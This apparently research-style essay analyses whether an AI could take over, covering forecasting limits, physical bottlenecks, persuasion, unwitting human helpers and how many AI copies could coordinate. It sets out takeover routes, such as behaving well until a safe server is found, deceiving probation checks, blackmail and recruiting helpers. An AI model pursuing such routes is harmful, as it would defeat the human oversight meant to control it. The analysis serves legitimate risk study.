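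Frequent correction can help even more than avoidance. Suppose a player launches the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre of the intended line and then only watches. The error is 12.5 millimetres after three bounces and more than 6 centimetres after four. Now suppose the player could nudge the ball after every bounce, back to within a tenth of a millimetre of where it should be. The measurements and nudges would not need atomic precision, and the error would grow to only half a millimetre before each nudge, however many times the ball bounced.

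The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied the same trade-off for decisions in general. In their model, a decision-maker chooses a level of some activity, X, in each period. The best level, θ, varies unpredictably, and changing course is costly. The loss in each period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − X′)²

where X′ is the previous period's choice and α sets the cost of changing it. If α is zero, the decision-maker can simply follow each new short-term forecast, and long-term forecasts are worthless. As α rises, it pays to prepare earlier, because two small changes cost less than one large one.

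Even then, the distant future has little effect on the best policy. With α = 3, which is a high cost in this model, and a discount factor of 0.95 per period, the best policy weights conditions in each later period about 55% as much as those in the period before, so conditions ten periods ahead get about 0.2% of the weight of present ones. As the American Economic Association explains, long-run forecasts matter most when people have only one chance to decide, as farmers do when they choose a crop at the start of the season.

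Because of this exception, chaos should do more to prevent a sudden takeover than a gradual one. An AI that gained influence gradually, by taking over more of the work of firms and governments, could adjust its plans every day and would hardly need to know what the world would look like in five years. An AI that attacked suddenly couldn't take the attack back once it was in the open, and its success might depend on how armies, officials and the public reacted to a situation that had never occurred before.

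Steering also has drawbacks that Millner and Heyen's model leaves out. Conditions in the model vary at random, whereas human opponents would notice an AI's corrections and respond with their own. An AI that had to keep its plan secret would risk detection with each intervention. Defenders could also adjust as events unfolded, and they could do so openly.

### Humans with AI tools against an AI with a plan

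In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that humans could hold their own against a hostile AI because prediction has limits. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and at least parts of science, but doubted that it would do so at long-range strategy.

They distinguish between short-term and long-term goals. A short-term goal leads to something people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a won game of chess. A long-term goal, such as maximising a country's GDP over the next generation, requires planning across many years and many people, and nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They ascribe a goal to an AI if, in hindsight, pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation for what the AI did. Under this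 definition, a system that drives cars or trades shares can count as short-term even though it acts on its own.

An AI that set out to take over would need a long-term goal, and Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone could build such an AI. But by then its human opponents would have short-term AIs to help them write secure software, detect intruders and compare the likely effects of decisions. The long-term AI could count on winning only if systems like it were far more powerful than short-term ones in several key fields, so that any country or company without them was at a severe disadvantage.

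Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would have more than a small advantage in long-term strategy, mainly because they think the returns to intelligence diminish as plans get longer. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but over a month neither does better than historical averages. They expect the same in business and politics, where so many people interact that elaborate strategies soon run into events nobody foresaw. AI's advantage would then be greatest in planning over moderately long periods.

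In one thought experiment, two firms with equally good engineers compete. One has a human chief executive who employs AI engineers and advisers, and the other is run entirely by AI. If extra intelligence adds little to long-term strategy, the second firm gains little from its AI chief executive. A human chief executive can also use plans that no human would have thought of, since checking a plan is usually easier than finding it. In the inequality between attacking power and resistance, short-term AI improves t, the defenders' tools, while the unpredictability of long plans makes P level off as a rises.

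AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) accepts part of this argument but rejects the conclusion. Each further gain in intelligence brings less benefit as the horizon lengthens, but the skill needed for the best possible performance doesn't have to fall, because good rules of thumb for a chaotic situation can themselves be hard to find. People are also bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. On this view, Barak and Edelman give a good reason to expect a smaller gap between humans and AI than one might have thought, but no reason to expect it to be close to zero.

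The two firms may also differ in speed. If the human chief executive needs a day to read the advisers' proposals and choose one, while the AI needs a minute, the all-AI firm can respond to events more than a thousand times a day. That would be a great advantage to anyone who relies on steering. The essay mentions a discouraging precedent from chess, where teams of humans and computers used to beat computers playing alone. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and Barak and Edelman presume that the human players had become superfluous. The precedent is not conclusive, because chess isn't chaotic the way business is, but people could become superfluous in other fields for the same reason.

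A long plan can also consist of short steps. An AI might need to break into a data centre this week, earn money this month and win a contract this year, with no long-term strategy beyond gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at steps of this length. Their argument therefore depends on defenders having equally good short-term AI, using it in time and being able to trust it, and limits on prediction don't guarantee any of these conditions.

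### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman support their claim about diminishing returns with data on Swedish men who took cognitive tests for the army and later entered prominent occupations. The scores average 5, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
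| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

The chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman infer that long-range decisions depend less on processing information quickly, which they consider AI's main potential advantage. They argue that if this ability were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above average.

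One weakness is that doctors have to get through a selective education, while mayors don't have to pass an examination. If medical schools admitted people at random from the top 27% of scorers, and scores followed a normal distribution, doctors would average about 7.4, which matches the actual figure. This would be true even if differences above the cut-off had no effect on their work. The scores may therefore reflect admission to a profession more than the demands of the work.

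Leaders also shouldn't be expected to come from the top 0.1% in intelligence if leadership requires several abilities. AI Impacts gives charisma as an example, and notes that a trade-off between intelligence and charisma would explain the Swedish figures equally well. Suppose that 16 unrelated traits, including intelligence, contribute equally to success, and that boards choose chief executives from the top 0.1% by total score. These executives would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in total score, but only 0.84 above it on each trait. On the Swedish scale that is 6.7, the average for large firms. Intelligence would still be as useful as any other trait, and a candidate with much more of it would do better.

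The table also contains some evidence against Barak and Edelman. The average score of chief executives rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest, and running a large firm presumably involves more people and longer plans. Higher ability may help managers run large firms, or it may only help them get the job.

Barak and Edelman reasonably reply that firms pay their chief executives so much that they would hire cleverer ones if it made them more money. This suggests that, among the people available, a slightly higher test score is rarely what a firm needs most. But all of these people fall within the ordinary human range, so their scores can't show how well a firm would do under a leader who had read every contract it ever signed and could talk to all its customers at once.

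### Learning to plan by trial and error

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train AI for long-term goals through reinforcement learning. If each step has a probability p of leading to a dead end, an attempt of H steps avoids them all with probability (1 − p)^H. When p is 5%, this probability is 36% for 20 steps but only 0.6% for 100, so a system attempting 100-step tasks would almost never succeed and would get very little to learn from.

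In 2022 they wrote that reinforcement learning had had "very limited success" outside games and other simple settings. Recent gains in mathematics and programming show that this is no longer true. Language models had already learned a great deal from text before this training, which probably helped by reducing fatal mistakes. If p, the chance of a fatal mistake at each step, falls from 5% to 0.1%, an attempt of 1,000 steps avoids all such mistakes 37% of the time.

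Another part of their objection has held up better. A firm can't repeat a decade to try a different strategy, whereas a chess program can return to an earlier position and try a different move, and a model can attempt the same mathematics problem a thousand times.

Forecasting companies have found a partial substitute. They give an AI a snapshot of past data, ask it to predict what happened next and repeat the exercise with different instructions, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This procedure is easy to get wrong, because information about the outcome can leak into the snapshot. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this problem as a reason to doubt several claims that AI had matched superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting. Even a perfect snapshot records only what people did, so the AI can't learn from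 it what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

Computer games do allow such comparisons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies human and AI predictions, is using Freeciv, a strategy game about the growth of civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and observe the effect. The institute is using the game to test forecasts, but developers could train planners in the same way. Nobody yet knows how much of that skill would carry over to real societies.

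### How well AI systems forecast

If the best human forecasters were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI systems would catch up with them and then stop improving. They have nearly caught up. In ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, forecasters estimate the probabilities of events whose outcomes are still unknown. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others from databases on subjects such as economic conditions and share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

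Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answering new questions. The Institute adjusts for this statistically, but the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most questions with known outcomes are those with the shortest horizons. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are sound, and the second means that the test provides little evidence about long-range planning.

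The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest in which people and AI systems forecast at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
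| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap nearly closed within about a year. The latest difference, 0.26 points, is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but these figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the bots could be clearly better or clearly worse. Individual professionals also took the top four places on a leaderboard that ranked people and bots separately.

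An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition with hundreds of entrants, for the first time in September 2026. The Hindustan Times cautions that the human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville similarly compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. A year earlier he thought AI could not compete with top forecasters, but he now considers it close. He thinks its main advantage is that it can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week.

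None of these results settles whether AI will stop at the level of the best humans or go past it. One sign of a nearby limit is that market prices are very hard to beat. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, almost all of which received the market price with the question. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price alone, and none did reliably better after correction for the number of tests. But a price combines the information of many traders, some of whom use AI, so it is a much higher standard than any single person's judgement.

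A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, is evidence that ordinary people are far from the limit of prediction. Superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. In the pinball machine, no feasible improvement in measurement would take a player from predicting 6 bounces to predicting 30. If political and economic events behaved like the pinball, a fivefold difference between two groups of people would be very hard to explain. The regular forecasters were evidently missing much that was predictable, and the superforecasters may have been missing some too.

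A planner also needs to compare what will happen if it takes a certain action with what will happen if it doesn't, and these contests mostly leave out such conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Researchers there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still fell short of top superforecasters. Forecasts over many years are even harder to assess, because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, believes human judgement still has an advantage in forecasts that long.

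Unpredictability also hurts defenders. Astral Codex Ten notes that the best forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. People who can't tell when AI will become capable of takeover may prepare too late, and an AI can benefit from that even if its own forecasts are poor.

### Managing money and shops

Trading requires acting on forecasts, which forecasting contests do not. The Hindustan Times reports that the forecasting company FutureSearch started with $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi in June 2026 and gained 6% by September, betting where its AI disagreed with the market price. This is compatible with Dominus's result, since a trader can choose a few promising questions while ForecastBench scores its entrants on all of them. A developer at another forecasting company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best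 return in Kalshi's history, so it is a poor guide to what such systems usually earn, and luck may explain much of it.

In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, setting prices, managing stock and dealing with customers. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. This is weak evidence about AI managers today, because it covers one month and one model that newer ones have long since replaced. The losses also had little to do with chaos. A shopkeeper can avoid selling below cost without knowing who will come in next week, so better training could correct these mistakes.

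## Physical work, experiments and human cooperation as limits on takeover

An AI with an excellent plan for taking over would still need experiments to test its ideas, materials and machines to build things, money, access to the right places and computer systems, and people to do whatever machines can't. Suppose it designs a much better military drone. The design gives it no military power until someone has flown prototypes, bought motors and batteries, and found a factory with workers to run it. If any of these inputs is scarce enough, the AI's attacking power will level off even if its ability keeps rising without limit.

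### Capability and power

This distinction is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The paper defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people have much the same bodies and brains as their distant ancestors, but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools.

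Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to loss of control into two steps. An AI gains power as its capability grows, then uses that power against human interests. They accept that capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, so their argument doesn't depend on a limit to capability. They think people who worry about superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and concentrate on preventing the second through alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first. Their methods, which come largely from engineering and computer security, include giving each system only the access its job requires, monitoring it, and making its actions reversible. They expect companies to do much of this on their own initiative, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

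Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that self-improving AI would not change their conclusion, because many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI and it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a system that can rewrite its own code still has to wait for a building permit. But they also write that these limits "should be" external, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. To that extent they are recommending a policy, which companies can change by giving their AI more access later.

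The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor look mainly at cautious institutions. A hospital may take years to approve a program that predicts sepsis, but one survey found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Another found that adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. But such surveys count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion also still makes the decision. The surveys therefore show that formal approval processes do little to slow AI's spread, but they don't show that AI has gained power.

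Which organisations adopt AI matters more. The AI Futures Project expects the most important ones to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and mentions contracts worth $800 million between the US Defense Department and four AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. That is reasonable in an essay mostly about the economy, but it leaves a large gap in any argument about takeover, because armed forces control more destructive machinery than anyone else and have rivals who give them a reason to automate it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, expects AI systems to become more numerous and more capable, and to become part of military and economic systems. An AI that an army had already installed in its systems would not have to build an army of its own to take over.

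Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on something like a probationary period. Before anyone trusts an AI with important decisions, it has to perform well at less important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This should catch incompetent systems, but it is less reliable against a system that seeks power and behaves well to get it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, and observe that developers can examine an AI's internals, which employers can't do with an employee. Probation could work if this examination became good enough to detect hidden aims, but good behaviour during the trial period would not by itself be enough evidence that a system could be trusted.

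### What only a test can show

In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made a case against superintelligent takeover that depends more on knowledge than on access. He gave the example of a new rocket, which a million AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people could design much sooner than a human team. Somebody would still have to build and test it. The AIs couldn't replace the test with a simulation, because every simulation of something so complicated relies on simplifying assumptions, which engineers check against a real launch. And if a supplier had given the wrong specifications for a part, the AIs would have simulated a different rocket from the one on the launch pad.

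One reader replied that engineers simulate a new skyscraper design and get it right the first time, without building prototypes to see if they collapse. An AI could similarly learn from the records of past tests. It could still run tests of its own, provided they were few and quick enough for it to outmanoeuvre its human opponents.

Engineers can trust their simulations of a skyscraper because people have spent well over a century loading beams until they broke and recording the results. An AI could use such records for anything that resembles what people have already built, but it would find little on an entirely new technology, such as advanced nanotechnology. The need for tests is therefore a serious obstacle to a takeover that depends on new inventions, and a much smaller one to a takeover that uses existing weapons, networks and companies.

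Lee also argued that much useful knowledge is scattered across the heads and private files of people throughout an industry, and that some of it has never been written down. An AI could ask these people, but not much faster than a human could, and if employees began to get oddly specific questions from a stranger, their company would probably tell them to stop answering. These obstacles work well against an outsider, but an AI that the company already used to summarise meetings and answer customers would have seen much of the information, and nobody would find its questions odd.

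The AI Futures Project objects more broadly that how much experience a learner needs depends on how efficiently it learns. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because developers can't let cars crash millions of times to learn. But teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI couldn't eventually learn as efficiently as people, or more so, and notes that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from. Better learning would reduce the number of experiments an AI needed, but each experiment would still take just as long.

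### How much a physical bottleneck slows a project

The effect of slow physical work is easy to calculate. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes on physical work nobody can speed up, and let s be the factor by which AI speeds up everything else. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. If the drone project takes ten months, of which three are physical work, f is 0.3. An AI that thinks ten times as fast as the human designers cuts the other seven months to three weeks, and the project takes 3.7 months. An infinitely fast AI would still need three months, so the project could never be more than about 3.3 times faster.

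| Physical share of the project | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Infinitely fast thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If at least 30% of the work is physical, the first tenfold increase in thinking speed brings most of the possible gain. A rival whose AI was another ten times faster would finish the drone only about 19 days earlier.

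The limit of 3.3 assumes that the physical work stays the same, which a clever planner would try to change. Suppose the three months consist of six test flights, each with two weeks of preparation. If a better designer needed only two flights, the physical work would take one month, and the project could be up to ten times faster. If all six flights were necessary but none depended on another's results, six teams could run them at the same time. The physical work would then take two weeks, and the project could be up to twenty times faster. But if every flight depended on what went wrong in the one before, extra teams wouldn't save any time.

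A physical bottleneck only delays the result, as do limits on the speed of self-improvement. The delay protects people if they notice the project and use the extra time.

### RAND's study of extinction

In a 2025 study, the American research organisation RAND assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and examined the physical obstacles to its doing so. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely dispersed. They then looked for scenarios that would disprove it.

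| Route | What the AI would have to control | What the team concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The means of launching the world's 12,000 or more warheads | Catastrophic, but probably not extinction |
| Pandemic | A way to cause a pandemic that also reached isolated communities | A plausible extinction threat, though immensely hard to carry out |
| Climate change | Industrial production of greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide, out of sight of international monitors | Possible with those gases, but not by speeding up ordinary warming |

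The main obstacle in all three cases is that a few thousand survivors might be enough to rebuild the species. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves once they knew what was happening. The climate route needs a few hundred megatons of gas, which is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year, but an industry of that size would be hard to hide.

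Vermeer's team also identified four things the AI would need to do whichever route it took: adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who supported it were gone. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that someone could plausibly create an AI able to do all four, perhaps without intending to.

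Takeover is in some ways an easier goal than extinction. An AI could control everyone else even if survivors on a remote island prevented extinction, and it could keep people working in the power stations instead of having to manage without them. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI which had already gained control could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, and could order one part of the population to kill another. This argument assumes the AI has already taken over, so it is little evidence about whether takeover is feasible. It does show that the obstacles RAND identifies apply mainly to an AI that tries to exterminate people while they can still resist.

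### A trial of AI advice in the laboratory

In a randomised trial published in 2026, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI can give practical skills to people who lack them. They assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a series of biology tasks, either with AI models or with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

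Those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups almost equal, so the trial can't show that AI made people worse at the work. It was also too small to detect anything but a large benefit. The researchers later combined the results of the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the margin of error included the possibility of no effect. A gain of that size could still matter, because if it applied independently to each of three tasks in a row, success at all three would become 2.7 times as likely.

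The result supports Lee's view that written advice is a poor substitute for practice, at least for the models available in mid-2025. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for later models. It also doesn't show how much AI helps people who already have the skills, which matters because an AI with money would hire experienced technicians rather than novices. Nor does it show what an AI could do if it controlled the equipment itself.

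### Persuading people

An AI without a body could get people to act for it. Barak and Edelman doubted that AI would be much better than humans at social manipulation, just as they doubted it would be much better at long-range strategy. In a discussion with readers on Understanding AI, Lee gave a reason for such doubts. He argued that people are easiest to persuade when they trust the speaker and feel connected to them, and that talking face to face works better than a phone call, which works better than text. An AI would start with no friends and could not meet people in person.

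In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These are demanding comparisons, since canvassers who can't raise money soon lose their jobs. The results are strong evidence that persuasion doesn't require friendship, at least when the request is small.

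The study does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction that AI will do no better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They criticised earlier tests in which people only had to say whether they believed a claim, or give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity anyway. The same criticism applies to the new fundraising result, which shows that an AI can get more people to do something generous and fairly cheap. That is weak evidence about whether it could persuade a technician to risk prison.

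The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the best humans should mark the limit of persuasion. Someone who had only met the people of one village could hardly have predicted how persuasive Ronald Reagan would be. Narayanan and Kapoor reply on AI as Normal Technology that they never meant a fixed biological limit, since people will use AI to improve their own abilities. That may keep human persuaders competitive with AI, but it doesn't help the person being persuaded, who has to resist both.

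Dangerous help is also harder to obtain than a donation because a donor only has to agree once, while a conspirator has to do the work and keep quiet for months. Suppose each helper independently has a 1% chance each week of quitting, confessing or carelessly exposing the plan. A plan with one helper then has a 59% chance of surviving a year, and a plan with ten has about a 0.5% chance. A more persuasive AI could recruit ten people more quickly, but to get back to 59% it would have to make them ten times as dependable, with a weekly risk of 0.1% each. Debates and appeals for money don't measure whether an AI can keep people loyal in this way.

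### Helpers who don't know

Lee applied similar reasoning to a larger project in another discussion on Understanding AI. He imagined an AI trying to build a robot army with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. Almost everywhere in the developed world, it would need a permit for the factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airfields, and governments would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce plenty of light weapons, but not the heavy equipment needed to win a global war.

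This is a strong argument against a secret army, but Lee's readers pointed out that people often help with things they don't understand. Workers in automated warehouses already pick and pack items on a computer's instructions, without knowing what the customer wants them for. Anyone who can earn money by remote work can pay people to run errands in cities the payer has never visited. An AI could also read someone's email and blackmail them. People who think they have an ordinary job have nothing to confess, so adding more of them hardly increases the weekly risk in the calculation above.

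Lee replied that he couldn't see how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would lead to control of the world, and he has a point. Each unwitting helper contributes something small, and whoever assembled the pieces into a serious weapon would probably recognise it. The situation would be different if the dangerous equipment already existed and somebody had put an AI in charge of it for good reasons. Soldiers who maintain an automated air defence system would believe they were serving their country, and they would report anyone who tried to stop them. Lee agreed that people would be in trouble if they gave AI control of weapons and key infrastructure and it turned against them, and he proposes avoiding this by not giving it that control.

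### Robots and automated laboratories

Much of the protection described so far comes from machines still needing people to maintain them. Few if any robots can repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, so an AI that lost all human help would soon lose its electricity. This dependence gives an AI a strong reason not to kill everyone, but it is a weaker constraint on an AI that could keep people working.

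In a conversation with Lee in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that companies were making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that they were not yet very useful. She suspects that their control software holds them back more than their hardware does, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If she is right, the physical limit on takeover depends partly on the capability limit. Better AI could make existing robots useful through a software update, and would give companies a reason to build many more.

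The number of robots would still be a constraint for some time. If 50,000 humanoid robots worked around the clock and each did as much per hour as a person, they would replace about 150,000 workers on eight-hour shifts. That is fewer people than the largest carmakers employ, and some of the robots would have to repair the others. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI faces more barriers in industry than in offices, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories, but it expects AI to help overcome these barriers, partly by dealing with the bureaucracy.

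Automated laboratories ease a different part of the limit. One of Lee's readers on Understanding AI pointed to BacterAI, a system from 2023 that can run 10,000 experiments with bacteria in a day, though the bacteria still take as long to grow as in any other laboratory. Such automation helps most when a researcher can try many possibilities at once, as with the six drone teams' independent flights. When each experiment depends on the last, the laboratory saves only the time that people would have spent handling samples or away from work. Someone also has to supply and repair the laboratory.

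For the near future, then, an AI would get physical power faster through human workers and existing organisations than through its own robots. Whether robots change that depends partly on policy. One of Lee's readers proposed banning robots with human-level dexterity, so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another preferred to allow them if an on-site operator controlled them and they took no orders from the internet. With one operator for every ten robots, this would be much cheaper than a ban. The first reader objected that an inspector can see whether a robot has dexterous hands but can't easily tell if it has a wireless connection, and that rivals all over the world would have a strong economic incentive to cheat.

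## How large numbers of AI copies can replace individual superiority

An AI that has to work through human helpers and existing organisations may not need to be cleverer than the people who oppose it if it has a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky makes this argument in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He thinks a superintelligent AI could probably win by inventing weapons and manipulating people, but he sets that route aside and asks what would happen if AI were only about as capable as a person working remotely.

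In Karnofsky's scenario, a company trains the first such system in about 2036. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system, so the company could use its training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be over a thousand times Google's workforce, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, which might bring their number into the billions. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

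People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky concedes that most servers are concentrated in a few areas, so the copies would need a safe place to run before anyone realised what they were doing. They might pay human allies to rent property for them, or falsify a company's records so that they appeared to be working. Until they had a safe place, they would mostly behave well. He thinks a world that deployed few AIs could be even more dangerous, because a single AI that copied itself would have little competition for server space.

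All of this assumes that the copies coordinate against humanity. Karnofsky states this as a premise and doesn't argue for it in the essay. In the notation used earlier, he argues that a large number of systems (n) can make up for the modest ability of each one (a) if their coordination (k) is high.

### Counting the copies

The number of copies that can run at once is

copies = C / c

where C is the computation available per second and c is the computation one copy uses per second. Karnofsky's figure depends on the ratio between training and running. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so 300 million copies running for a year add up to about 10¹⁶ seconds of work. Training must therefore take about 10¹⁶ times as much computation as running one copy for a second. If the true ratio were 10¹⁴, the same computers would support only three million copies. Karnofsky took his inputs from a report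 by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much computation such an AI would need.

More recent inputs come from an investigation into a hacking incident at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records. OpenAI at first let them process 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, then 180 million and finally 400 million. Since one model uses roughly the same computation for each token, we can estimate how many copies could run at once by dividing the tokens available per minute by the tokens each copy needs per minute.

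| Tokens per copy per minute | 40 million available | 180 million available | 400 million available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 copies | 180,000 copies | 400,000 copies |
| 10,000 | 4,000 copies | 18,000 copies | 40,000 copies |
| 100,000 | 400 copies | 1,800 copies | 4,000 copies |

A copy that mostly writes might need only 1,000 tokens a minute, which is several times faster than people speak. One that rereads long files at every step could need 100,000. The number of copies that one customer can run on one model therefore varies by a factor of a hundred. That number also doesn't measure OpenAI's total capacity, which must be larger.

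Estimates based on hardware vary just as widely. A hypothetical data centre with a million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could run 100 million copies if each copy needed 10¹³ operations a second. It could run between 100,000 and a million if each needed 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, the range of estimates for the brain that Hutter cites. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so all these figures are too high.

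A copy that never rests can also do the work of more than four full-time employees at the same speed and quality, because it can run for 8,760 hours a year while an employee works about 2,000. But an attacker can only run copies on computers it controls or can pay for. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, and an AI without a sponsor would have to earn or steal that much.

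The million professional-level copies in the earlier example are thus well within the formula's range. The task determines whether a million copies could accomplish what one better AI could.

### Many attempts and shared secrets

Some attacks need only one success. An intruder can send a fraudulent message to every employee of a company, and one careless reply may be enough. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

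1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and ten thousand have a chance above 99.9%. An attacker with a 50% chance per attempt would need ten attempts to reach that level. Here, many attempts make up for low skill, as long as each has some chance of success and the defenders don't learn from the failures.

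Other plans need many participants to act together without any of them exposing the plan. If each of 700 agents independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays hidden is 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 3%. With ten agents, the chance is about 95%. Adding participants makes exposure more likely, as it did with the human helpers in the previous section.

Both calculations assume independence, but copies of one model are not independent, because the same training gives them the same blind spots and inclinations. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, over many attempts. Some of those tasks are probably impossible, and running more copies would not help with them.

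Suppose there is a 10% chance that a target has a flaw the model can find. If it does, each copy has a 1% chance of success. Otherwise no copy can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of ten thousand copies succeeds is now only 10%. Similarly, suppose there is a 5% chance that training has made a model willing to report conspiracies. If it has, each copy has a 10% chance of reporting one. Otherwise no copy will.

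| | Independent | Shared flaws and inclinations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 10,000 attempts bring a success (0.1% each on average) | Over 99.9% | 10% |
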